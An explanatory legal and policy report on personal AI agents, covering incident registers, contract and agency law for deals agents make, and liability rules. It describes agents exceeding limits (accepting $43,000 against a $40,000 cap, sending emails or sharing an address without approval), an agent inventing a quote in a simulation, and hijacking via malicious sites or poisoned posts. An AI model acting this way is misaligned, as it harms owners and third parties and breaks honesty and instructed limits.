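The OECD's system collects news articles automatically and uses AI to summarise and classify them. Its entry *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) combines three problems with different causes: deleted email, probably Yue's; lost hard-drive data; and ClawJacked, a vulnerability that let malicious websites take over agents on people's computers. One of the entry's five articles is about using OpenClaw in robots and, according to the system's note, describes no actual harm.

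| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the entry | A human editor | An AI system |
| What the Yue entry covers | One event | Several events and a vulnerability |
| Articles attached | One | Five |
| Speed | Entry created nearly four months later | Articles collected within days of publication |
| Best use | Reading about a particular case | Finding news coverage to check |

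Adding up the entries from both would count Yue's inbox twice and could count several unrelated OpenClaw problems as one.

### Why a count doesn't give a rate

Incident registers can't be used to work out how often agents fail, because they record only some of the failures and not how many times people used the agents. Ten bad restaurant bookings could mean a failure rate of 10% or one in a million, depending on whether agents made 100 bookings or ten million.

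Growth makes incident counts harder to interpret. Instinct's user base was reportedly growing by 10% a day, which would double it in just over a week. If one user in 1,000 has a bad booking each week, 10,000 users would have ten bad bookings a week. Once the user base doubled, there would be about 20, even if the service were no worse. Similarly, Manifold's disclosures rose about sevenfold, but if the use of agents rose tenfold over the same period, each use may have become safer.

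Even if the number of uses were known, unreported failures would make the failure rate uncertain. Instinct's owners were spending at a rate of more than $1 billion a year, which would be about five million purchases if the average were $200. Ten public complaints a year would then suggest a failure rate of one in 500,000 purchases, but if only one unhappy owner in 100 posts about it, the true rate would be one in 5,000. An owner might accept the first risk but not the second, and can't determine from public evidence which one they face.

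Providers could supply much better figures. Meta's Sentinel already checks each action that Muse proposes, so Meta could report how many emails Muse sent and how many complaints followed. Schwab could compare the number of agents it blocked with its total logins, although this would still leave out the agents it missed.

### What coding sessions show about approval

In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, people with hundreds of sessions used full automatic approval about twice as often as beginners. These figures record what people did, so they are better evidence about approval than owners' recollections.

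The rise may reflect who keeps using the agent rather than people growing more relaxed. People who find constant prompts unbearable may switch them off early and then use the agent heavily, while cautious people may give up after a few sessions. The average would then rise even if nobody changed their mind. Comparing the same people's early and later sessions would show how much of the rise was due to growing trust.

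The data also covers coding work, where tests can reveal a mistake, but an owner has no similar test for a message to a landlord. People might therefore approve messages more carefully than code, or less carefully because a message looks easier to check. Anthropic's figures can't show which, and they record the approval setting, not whether anything went wrong.

### One in seven Britons

In November 2026, TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reported that one in seven Britons feared an AI agent with too much control over their lives might break the law and could get them into legal trouble. But people were reluctant to accept responsibility if an agent did break the law, and many would blame its designer.

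A random sample of 2,000 people would estimate a share of one in seven, or about 14%, to within about 1.5 percentage points, but the wording of the question could make a much bigger difference. More people would probably worry about an agent with "total control over your personal life", the situation TechRadar asks its readers to imagine, than about one that can send email but has to ask before spending money. The headline figure also combines people who own an agent with people who have never used one.

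Knowing whom people blame may be more useful than knowing how afraid they are. An owner who expects the designer to pay for a mistake has less reason to check what the agent sends, and may be surprised when a dealer, bank or court treats the message as the owner's own.

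## When an owner is bound by what the agent agreed

Suppose an owner tells her personal agent to buy a certain car for at most $40,000. The agent bargains with a dealer from her email address. While she is asleep, it writes "I accept $43,000" and puts her name at the bottom.

Courts mostly judge agreement by what each side's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person on the other side, not by what anyone privately wanted. This favours the dealer, who saw only an email from a buyer. But the owner didn't write that email. If a human assistant had sent it, agency law would decide whether it bound the owner, though the rules for software are less settled.

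### Why software is not an agent in law

In common-law countries, agency is a relationship in which two persons agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. This definition comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American case law that judges often follow, though it isn't a statute. Software isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this sense.

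In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares a program that makes contracts to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. DeMott concludes that a malfunction, even an unforeseen one, has the same consequences for the user as a malfunction of any other instrument. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who was acting for his own purposes, but that exception doesn't apply to the user of a program.

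DeMott was writing about programs that traded within limits set in their code. The car buyer's agent had a limit written in its instructions instead, and exceeded it. Courts may therefore borrow from the rules on human agents, who also sometimes exceed their instructions.

### Authority and ratification by analogy

Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* defines an agent as having actual authority to take an action if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to do so. A court can't question software about its beliefs, but it can consider what a sensible human assistant would have understood from the same instruction.

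A human assistant told to pay "at most $40,000" for a car might reasonably accept a price of $43,000 if it included 7.5% sales tax, because the car itself would cost exactly $40,000. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that law and computer science both have ways of handling such under-specified instructions, but that computer scientists have paid too little attention to the third parties who deal with an agent.

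Apparent authority protects those third parties. It exists when someone reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances aren't enough. DeMott gives two cases that show how this works:

- In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company's agent hired singers for recitals. The company had privately told him to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he promised it unconditionally, as was normal in the trade. The company had to honour the promise, because the singers had no reason to suspect the limit.
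- In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man ordered scrap railcars from an email address at a company's domain, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued the company and lost. The judge pointed out that otherwise even a night watchman with a company address could bind the firm.

A dealer can infer more from a personal email address than from a company one, because people expect only its owner to write from it. If the email is in the owner's name, the dealer doesn't know that an agent is involved, so he has no belief about its authority. A court would then probably treat the email as hers, or apply a related rule called estoppel, which can make a person liable for carelessly letting someone believe that a transaction was on her account.

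Even if the agent had no authority, the owner can ratify the deal afterwards, which makes it binding as if she had authorised it from the start. She can ratify by saying so or by behaving as though she accepts the deal, but she has to know the important facts. If the agent reports only "Car secured!" and she replies "Great", she hasn't knowingly agreed to a price of $43,000. She also can't ratify only part of the deal, such as the purchase but not the price.

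### What the American statutes settle

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model statute for electronic contracts. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under UETA, an "electronic agent" is a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, the official commentary treats such a program as a tool.

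UETA's main rule on electronic agents, which appears in Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the way people programmed and used the machine. The car buyer therefore can't get out of the contract merely because she was asleep.

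But the rule doesn't establish that she agreed to $43,000. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Automated transaction* leaves the terms of the contract to the ordinary law that applies to it. The explanatory note to UETA, in a copy held by the Alaska Legislature, also stresses that the act is not a general contracting statute. The drafters expected that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

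E-SIGN, a federal law from 2000, also applies in New York. It prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. The statute doesn't define when an action is legally attributable, which is what the owner and the dealer would be arguing about.

UETA also lets people cancel the result of a mistake they make while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must promptly report the mistake, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything they received, and not have benefited from it. An example is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page.

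The car buyer can't use this right, because the error was her own agent's. But it might help a salesman who types $34,000 when he means to offer the car for $43,000. If her agent accepts at once, he could argue that her software gave him no chance to correct the figure. UETA leaves most other errors to the ordinary law of mistake.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The law of mistake often depends on what the other side knew, so it is hard to apply when no person was watching. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in which two programs traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price.

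Quoine ran a trading platform and supplied most of the buy and sell offers on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched outside prices, and as a result few offers remained on the platform. The platform then wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether couldn't repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

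The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so the software could keep running when it had too few market prices. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had taken advantage of it. The majority looked at what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They considered whether he had set the price when he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he had not. The majority also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the platform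 would work, not about the terms of the contracts. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, believed the court should consider what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen reacted the next morning with an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and thought people shouldn't have to accept the results of an obvious malfunction.

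*Quoine* isn't binding outside Singapore, and it fits a personal agent poorly. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so a court could trace a trade back to the programmer's intentions. A language model can answer the same email in different ways, and its developers know nothing about this car. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count for such a system. The owner is the most natural candidate on her side because she wrote the instructions.

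The majority also reasoned that the traders had agreed to accept whatever the programs did, at least within their programmed limits. The car buyer could argue that her agent went outside its limit, so she never agreed to accept the result. The dealer would reply that a sentence in a prompt isn't a programmed limit, because the software can fail to follow it.

The majority's test would be easier to apply to a dishonest dealer. If a dealer used hidden text on its website to tell buyers' agents to ignore their budgets, it would have set out to profit from mistakes, even if it didn't know which buyers would make them.

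### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy didn't allow claims after travel. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

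The case gives only limited support for binding owners. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and it found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on. It didn't decide that the chatbot had made a contract. Air Canada was also a business that had chosen the chatbot, could check its answers, and expected customers to trust them. A court may expect less of a consumer whose agent writes to a car dealer, but she would probably fail, as Air Canada did, if she argued that her agent is a separate entity.

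*Moffatt* is more useful to her if the dealer's chatbot made the promise. But the customer in that case had read the chatbot's answer himself. If only her agent read the promise, she would have to persuade a court that the agent's reliance counts as hers.

### The UN model law and the European proposals

A model law from UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations' trade-law commission, directly addresses non-deterministic systems. The commission adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with a guide. It has no force until a country enacts it. It can cover consumer purchases, but consumer-protection law takes priority.

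Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to whoever used the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone doesn't change that. The guide recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering, for example, who deployed, controlled or benefited from the system. The car buyer set the task and would get the car, so the action is probably hers even if the agent runs on its provider's computers. Attribution doesn't settle every legal consequence, and she may still have a claim against the provider.

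Article 8, which countries can leave out, offers her a way to stop the dealer relying on the email. It has two conditions:

1. She could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The dealer knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Models sometimes exceeded their budgets in Zhu and colleagues' simulated purchases, so a dealer could argue that the owner should have expected an occasional overspend. The second condition protects a dealer who had no reason to suspect anything.

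The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legislators, has moved towards more protection for consumers. Its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) attribute an automated decision to the system's operator. In 2025 it adopted 25 model rules for digital assistants that make consumer contracts, as reported in its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*.

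According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 of the model rules limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm a contract, object to it or opt out. A confirmation step would have held the $43,000 email until the owner woke up, but a chance to object might have expired while the owner slept.

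At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether the rules were fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that some of the duties might hold back innovation. The European Law Institute has since been working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms that businesses and consumers could adopt without new legislation, as described in its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

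A consumer in the European Union may have a simpler way out, because existing law usually allows 14 days to withdraw from a purchase made at a distance. The United States has no general equivalent for car purchases.

### If the dealer knew about the $40,000 limit

Suppose the American owner had phoned the salesman and told him that software was handling her emails and couldn't go above $40,000 without her approval. She should win, because the agent had no actual authority to accept $43,000 and the dealer couldn't reasonably believe that it did.

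The outcome would be different if an earlier email had said only "my budget is $40,000". Buyers often name a budget and then exceed it, so the dealer could reasonably think the buyer had changed her mind. The dealer has to know that the agent lacked permission, not just that the buyer hoped to pay less.

She could also rely on mistake. American courts can release someone from a contract if they were wrong about a basic assumption, the error made the bargain materially worse for them, and the other side had reason to know. The phone call helps her prove that the dealer had reason to know. But the dealer could argue that she made a bad prediction about her software rather than a mistake about an existing fact, or that she accepted the risk by using it.

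The signed-writing rule gives her another argument. In most states, a buyer can resist a claim over goods worth $500 or more unless she or her authorised agent signed a written record. An email can be the record, and a typed name can be the signature if she adopted it intending to sign. If software added her name to a deal she had forbidden, she can deny that intention. In 1996, New York's highest court held that a sender's name printed automatically by a fax machine wasn't a signature. The answer is less clear for an AI agent that adds her name to each email, because she may have set it up to do that. A provider's terms may also give the agent wider power to sign than she realises.

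She could still lose all these arguments by ratifying the deal. If she reads the email and chooses a colour or pays a deposit, she has probably accepted the $43,000 price. If she replies that she will take the car for $40,000, she is making a new offer, which the dealer can refuse. Staying silent is risky if she knows the dealer is holding the car for her.

### If the dealer did not know

The owner has a much weaker case if the dealer saw only emails that seemed to come from an ordinary buyer. The agent still lacked actual authority, but she had kept her limit private, as the record company did in *Kidd*. A court would probably hold her to what the agent agreed by email.

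A claim of mistake is unlikely to help her if similar cars sell for about $43,000, because the dealer would have had no reason to suspect an error from the price. If the agent had accepted $430,000, the dealer would have known at once that something was wrong.

The signature may be her best argument, although a court that treats the email as hers will probably treat the name at the bottom the same way. She could also avoid being bound if the dealer's order form provides that neither side is bound until both have signed, because the email would then be only a step towards a contract. Ratification matters only if a court finds that the email didn't bind her.

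Even if she loses, she probably won't have to take the car, because a dealer that can resell it usually has to claim damages instead. If the dealer resells the car for $41,800, it can claim the $1,200 difference plus its costs. A dealer with plenty of identical cars might claim the profit on a lost sale, since it could have sold a car to each buyer.

### Tool or agent

Li treats AI agents as their owners' tools. An article in Communications of the ACM argues instead that the law should recognise sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents, because agency law already protects both the people who use agents and the people who deal with them. A stricter version of this view would hold an owner only to what she actually authorised.

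| Situation | Agent as her tool | Agency rules, including apparent authority | Only what she authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email in her name, dealer unaware of the limit | Bound | Probably bound | Not bound |
| Email in her name, dealer aware of the limit | Bound, unless the law of mistake releases her | Not bound | Not bound |
| Agent writes as her AI assistant, from its own mailbox, and claims authority for $43,000 | Bound | Depends on what she said or did | Not bound |

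The strict view is hardest to defend when the dealer didn't know about the buyer's private instruction. If her agent gets the car for $38,000, she can keep the bargain, but if it agrees to $43,000, she can produce the instruction and cancel. Dealers couldn't rely on any email from an agent. DeMott notes that business owners already try this with human agents, denying after a bad deal that they gave permission.

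The tool view is weakest when the dealer knew the owner had ruled out the deal. It still treats the assistant's acceptance as hers, and then relies on the law of mistake to release her. Agency law releases her directly, because the dealer could not reasonably have believed the assistant had authority to accept.

But agency law protects the other party less when the assistant is software. When a human assistant exceeds their authority and the principal isn't bound, the other party can usually sue the assistant for claiming authority they didn't have. Software has no money and can't be sued, so if a court decides the owner isn't bound, the other party has to bear the loss or look for a claim against the provider.

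The two theories give the same result in most ordinary purchases, and Tang doubted that the European rules' "tool" approach differs from agency. The results can differ when an agent says it is an AI. An agent such as Instinct, which has its own mailbox, might write, "I'm an AI assistant, and I'm authorised to pay $43,000." If the agent is treated as a tool, this counts as the owner's own statement. Under agency law, the agent's word alone doesn't establish its authority, so the dealer needs some sign of it from the owner herself, such as a phone call or a deposit she paid. A careful dealer who knows the email came from an agent would therefore ask her to confirm, but one who thinks she wrote it has no reason to.

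Whichever theory a court prefers, an owner can protect herself by having the agent state in every email that no agreement is binding until she signs it in person. This tells the dealer that the agent can't close the deal, and unlike the phone call, it doesn't reveal how much she is willing to pay.

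## Who pays when an agent causes harm

An owner who has to honour her agent's deal, or who has paid for its mistake, may be able to recover the money from the company that supplies the agent, the developer of the model inside it, the business the agent dealt with, her bank or an insurer. Her chances depend heavily on the kind of loss.

In September 2026 Matt Robb used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. According to screenshots he posted, Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out his address and arranged a pickup without him realising anyone was coming. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that Meta was investigating. It was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used one Robb had already granted.

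Suppose a sale like this went badly. If the buyer injured the seller, the seller would have a claim for bodily injury, which nearly every liability rule covers. If the agent accepted $100 too little, the seller would have lost only money, and many of those rules don't cover that kind of loss. If the only harm was that a stranger now knew where the seller lived, he might struggle to put a dollar value on it.

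### What the terms say

Instinct's terms of service let the agent enter into "agreements, commitments, or transactions" that bind the user, according to Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table*. Captain Compliance sells privacy software and relied on screenshots that circulated on X while the service was in private testing, so the wording may have changed since. The clause is part of the owner's contract with Instinct's provider, Spear Street Technology, and would make it hard for her to complain to the company that the agent had no authority to make any bookings. She could still argue that a general power to book tables didn't cover this booking, because she had asked only what was available.

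Instinct's privacy policy also warns users not to rely on the assistant for actions that require financial, legal or medical judgement. Accepting the risk of a $200 cancellation fee is arguably a small financial judgement. Spear Street could cite the warning against an owner who let the agent decide, although she would reply that the company sells the service to people who want an agent to make such decisions.

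Mentat Forge, the company behind the ai.com assistant, uses narrower wording. Its *User Terms and Conditions* (2026) describe an assistant that takes actions "that you authorize". This helps an owner whose agent did something she had ruled out. But the company could argue that by switching on an integration, she authorised every action it allows.

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that provides the software "without warranty of any kind" and excludes the authors' liability for any damages. Even without that clause, an owner would have trouble finding anyone to compensate her, because she got the program free and Steinberger handed the project to an open-source foundation, as Li notes. She probably pays a model developer under separate terms.

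Consumer software terms also commonly cap what the company will pay at a small fixed sum or at the fees the customer recently paid. On a $20 monthly plan, a cap of one year's fees would be $240. That would cover a $200 restaurant fee but not the $520 it might cost to replace a cancelled flight.

The businesses that agents deal with also write terms. Target's terms treat what an agent does for a customer as the customer's own act, according to SlashGear. A Target spokesperson said shoppers could still return or exchange what an agent had bought, which limits the damage from a wrong purchase. SlashGear found that Walmart and Etsy hadn't yet mentioned shopping agents in their terms.

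In its earlier terms, Moltbook expected people to monitor their agents. AiNews' *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions* reports that the new terms make each user "solely responsible" for an agent's actions and omissions. Moltbook's history shows why this could be unfair. Shortly after the site launched in January 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz found an exposed database key that let anyone change the posts agents were reading and acting on, Li reports. An attacker could have used those posts to make an agent send its owner's money or insult her employer. Under the new clause, Moltbook could claim that she was responsible, even though its own mistake had let the attacker in.

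Vogel reports that vendor contracts in EqualAI's simulated crisis did not specify who was responsible for an agent's mistakes. Consumer terms seldom leave this unspecified and usually hold the owner responsible.

### When consumer law overrides the terms

A contract between an owner and a provider doesn't bind outsiders. Someone defamed by an agent, for example, never agreed to Moltbook's terms and can sue whoever is legally at fault. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz says that contracts between AI vendors and the businesses that use their tools "do not bind consumers or regulators", according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The firm adds that courts may closely examine a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent.

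Consumer law can also strike out terms that the owner did accept. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that sells a service has to perform it with reasonable care and skill, and it can't use its terms to escape that duty. Unfair terms don't bind the consumer. If a supplier's carelessness lets its digital product damage a customer's device or other digital content, the supplier has to repair the damage or pay for it, even if the product was free. A British owner whose agent wiped her photographs might rely on this rule.

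The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces much of this law. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the CMA has consulted on simpler guidance about unfair terms, though the underlying law stays the same.

Meta changed its terms after several weeks of talks with the CMA, before Muse reached the UK on 24 November 2026, to make them what the regulator called "fairer for consumers". Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reports that the CMA didn't name the clauses and didn't formally approve Muse. British owners may therefore have better terms than American ones, but only a comparison of the two versions would show whether the changes affect who pays. The CMA also wants companies to explain what happens when something goes wrong, and it may still intervene.

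In March 2026 the CMA published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance for businesses that use agents to deal with their customers. It tells them, for example, to make sure their agents respect cancellation rights. A business is responsible for its agent even if another company designed or supplied it (Taylor Wessing, 2026). If an airline's agent wrongly refuses a refund to a passenger's agent, the airline can't tell the passenger to claim from its software supplier instead. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that businesses have the same responsibility for AI agents as for human agents, and that the guidance itself isn't legally binding.

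An agent might also quietly serve somebody other than its owner. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* describes a concern that companies might design agents to steer consumers towards what suits the company, or have a commercial incentive to do so. Suppose an agent buys £60 shoes from its provider's commercial partner when another shop sells them for £50. The owner gets the shoes she asked for but doesn't find out that she overpaid by £10. Muse launched in the UK with partners including Argos, ASOS and JD Sports. These partnerships give regulators a reason to check whether Muse favours those shops, though they don't show that it does.

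The United States has no general equivalent of the British act. State courts can refuse to enforce an extremely one-sided term, and they generally won't enforce one that excuses a company from liability for its own fraud. Some providers acknowledge such limits in their contracts. For example, the ai.com *User Terms and Conditions* state that they don't remove consumer rights that an agreement can't exclude.

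The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and in 2024 it did so against DoNotPay, an AI service that had called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service matched a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The same reasoning could apply to a provider that falsely advertises that its agent always asks before spending, but it wouldn't apply to one that promised nothing.

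### Negligence by the owner and the provider

Negligence is carelessness that harms someone the careless person had a duty to protect. The injured person has to prove the duty, the careless act, the harm, and that the act caused the harm.

How careful an owner has been depends partly on how much access she gives the agent, what she tells it, and how she reacts to the first sign of trouble. If an agent floods a stranger's phone with messages and the owner restarts it the next day with the same settings, a court would find it easier to blame her for a second flood than for the first. Similarly, the weeks that Summer Yue spent testing OpenClaw on a small inbox would count in her favour if the agent had lost somebody else's mail.

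A provider might be careless in how it designs the agent, describes its limits or responds to complaints. What the provider knew also matters, so once Bhatia and Stanton had publicly reported that Instinct sent emails without approval, Spear Street could hardly tell a later victim that it couldn't have foreseen the problem. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct that seems reasonable now may look negligent once the industry settles on common safeguards.

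Some safeguards are already spreading. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, Muse stops before actions that are hard to undo and shows a card with buttons for accepting or rejecting them. Meta's designers decided that a chat message wasn't enough to approve these actions. If another company's agent cancels a flight without asking for approval this way, the passenger can cite Muse as evidence that a safer design was practical.

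But American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for a purely financial loss, such as a lost airfare or a restaurant fee. They leave such losses to contract law, partly because one mistake can cost thousands of people money and the total could be enormous. The owner then has to rely on her contract with the provider, which probably limits what she can recover.

If both sides were careless, courts in most US states divide the loss. If an agent causes $10,000 of damage to its owner's computer, and a jury finds the owner 30% to blame for turning off every approval prompt, she would typically recover $7,000.

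Frankfurt Kurnit expects liability to be harder to divide when agents from different companies work together. A shopper's agent might misread a price because the shop's agent wrote it ambiguously. Each company would then have only part of the record and a reason to blame the other.

### Judging software that has no intentions

Some legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended. Fraud, for example, requires a false statement by someone who knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. Suppose a personal agent invents a lower quote to win a discount, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in a simulated business, and its owner never sees the message. On a strict reading, nobody had the state of mind that fraud requires, but the supplier has lost money.

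Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs aren't responsible for anything themselves, because people design, deploy and use them. They conclude that the law should hold those people to objective standards, which don't depend on what happened inside the software.

A court can assign liability without proof of what an actor actually intended in two ways. It can presume that the actor intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it did, or it can ignore intention and ask whether the conduct met a standard such as reasonable care. The strictest standard is strict liability, under which even a careful defendant has to pay. Courts already apply such rules to people. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at her phone can't escape liability by proving that she meant no harm.

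Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should owe a lighter duty because they replaced a human with an AI. If a company would have to pay when its purchasing clerk invents a quote, it should have to pay when its AI agent does. The argument is persuasive when applied to businesses, because a company could otherwise save both the clerk's wages and the compensation it would owe for mistakes.

Treating an agent like the human worker it replaced is harder in a household, because the owner may never have had an assistant. She also can't inspect the model. The provider built the agent and can change how it behaves, while the owner chose what it could access and what to ask for. A sensible court would judge each by what they controlled. Even then, some failures are hard to assign to either. If an owner writes a clear instruction and the product loses it when shortening a long conversation, she has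 done what a careful person would do, so whoever designed the shortening seems to be at fault.

An objective standard also needs something to compare the agent with. A court could ask whether a competent human assistant would have made the same mistake, or whether other agents on the market would have. These tests can give different answers because people and agents tend to make different mistakes. A person rarely sends 500 messages by accident, but would usually miss at least one email when reading 5,000 in an evening.

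Li writes that courts and regulators have applied this logic consistently, and cites the lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a discrimination claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software, so it could be directly liable along with them. In May 2025 the case gained nationwide collective status, which lets other rejected applicants join. The court hasn't yet decided whether Workday discriminated. The theory relies on anti-discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents, so it doesn't easily extend to a cancelled flight.

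### Agents as defective products

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product. In the United States, the claim usually concerns an unsafe design, a missing warning, or a flaw in one particular item. Design and warnings matter most for an agent. For a design claim, the claimant often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, such as a confirmation step before the agent's final click on an airline's website.

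American courts haven't settled whether software is a product under product liability law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a teenage boy had used before his suicide. Florida's attorney general has since used a similar theory against OpenAI, according to PYMNTS. Those cases involve far more serious harm than most personal agents have caused, and the rule against recovering purely financial losses usually applies to product claims as well.

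The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume the defect or the link if she shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can't exclude this liability in its terms.

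The directive lists the losses it covers, and a mistake by a personal agent often isn't among them:

| Loss | Covered by the new directive? |
|---|---|
| Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to private property | Yes, apart from the defective product itself |
| Deleted or corrupted personal files | Yes, if restoring them costs money |
| Deleted files used for work | No |
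| Cancellation fee or lost airfare | No, if the loss is only financial |
| Disclosure of a private address | Not by itself |

An owner who can restore her email from the trash for free has no loss to claim. If she has to pay a specialist €300 to recover family photographs, she may have a claim. The earlier directive excluded the first €500 of property damage, but the new one has no such threshold.

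The developer of a defective model can be liable along with the company that built it into an agent. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, which may protect OpenClaw's volunteers. A company that sells an assistant built on OpenClaw would be liable for defects in the free code it used.

The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. An owner who has lost only money therefore depends on her contract, consumer law and her country's ordinary law. The EU's AI Act gives companies duties according to their place in the supply chain, but it relies mainly on regulators and fines and doesn't set up a way to compensate her.

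### California's AB 316

AB 316, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, removes one defence for anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI they developed, modified or used. They can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Air Canada tried much the same argument when it told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still dispute causation. The law expressly allows evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to other people. PYMNTS describes the law as barring the argument that the AI itself caused the harm, which is a little too broad.

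Suppose an agent gives a Californian seller's address to a buyer, who later burgles the house. If the seller sues the provider, under AB 316 the provider can't defend itself by arguing that the agent shared the address on its own. But it can argue that the seller had allowed the agent to share the address, that the burglar already knew it, or that nobody could have predicted a burglary from an ordinary sale. The seller also still has to prove that the provider was careless or that the agent was defective, because AB 316 creates no new right to compensation.

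Vogel describes AB 316 as stopping companies from avoiding liability, but the word "used" in the law also covers individuals. If an owner's agent harasses a neighbour, she can't escape the neighbour's claim by saying that the agent acted on its own. The law may therefore help an owner who sues a provider, but limit her defence when someone sues her.

### The Hawley and Murphy proposal

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want federal anti-hacking law to apply to people who develop or operate an agent that recklessly does damage, according to Vogel. In law, a reckless person knows about a serious risk and ignores it. A developer that released an agent despite evidence that it broke into websites could plausibly be held liable. An owner probably wouldn't be liable the first time her agent unexpectedly did damage.

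The anti-hacking act defines damage as harm to data or to the working of a computer. If the proposal keeps that definition, it could cover an agent that deletes a company's files but probably not one that books an unwanted restaurant table. The proposal could also worry open-source developers, who can't supervise the people who download their code. Li reports that by February 2026 a review of OpenClaw's add-on marketplace had found 341 malicious entries, which had compromised more than 9,000 installations. The people who wrote those add-ons are the obvious culprits, but prosecutors may find OpenClaw's known developers much easier to reach.

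### When a bank has to refund a transfer

In the United States, Regulation E limits how much consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that the consumer authorised the transfer.

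However, a customer who gives somebody access to her account is fully liable for that person's transfers, even ones she didn't agree to, until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the customer gave them. If she gives her brother her card and PIN to withdraw $100 and he takes $900, she can't recover the other $800 from the bank. Carelessness alone doesn't remove her protection, so a customer who writes her PIN on her card is still protected if a thief finds it.

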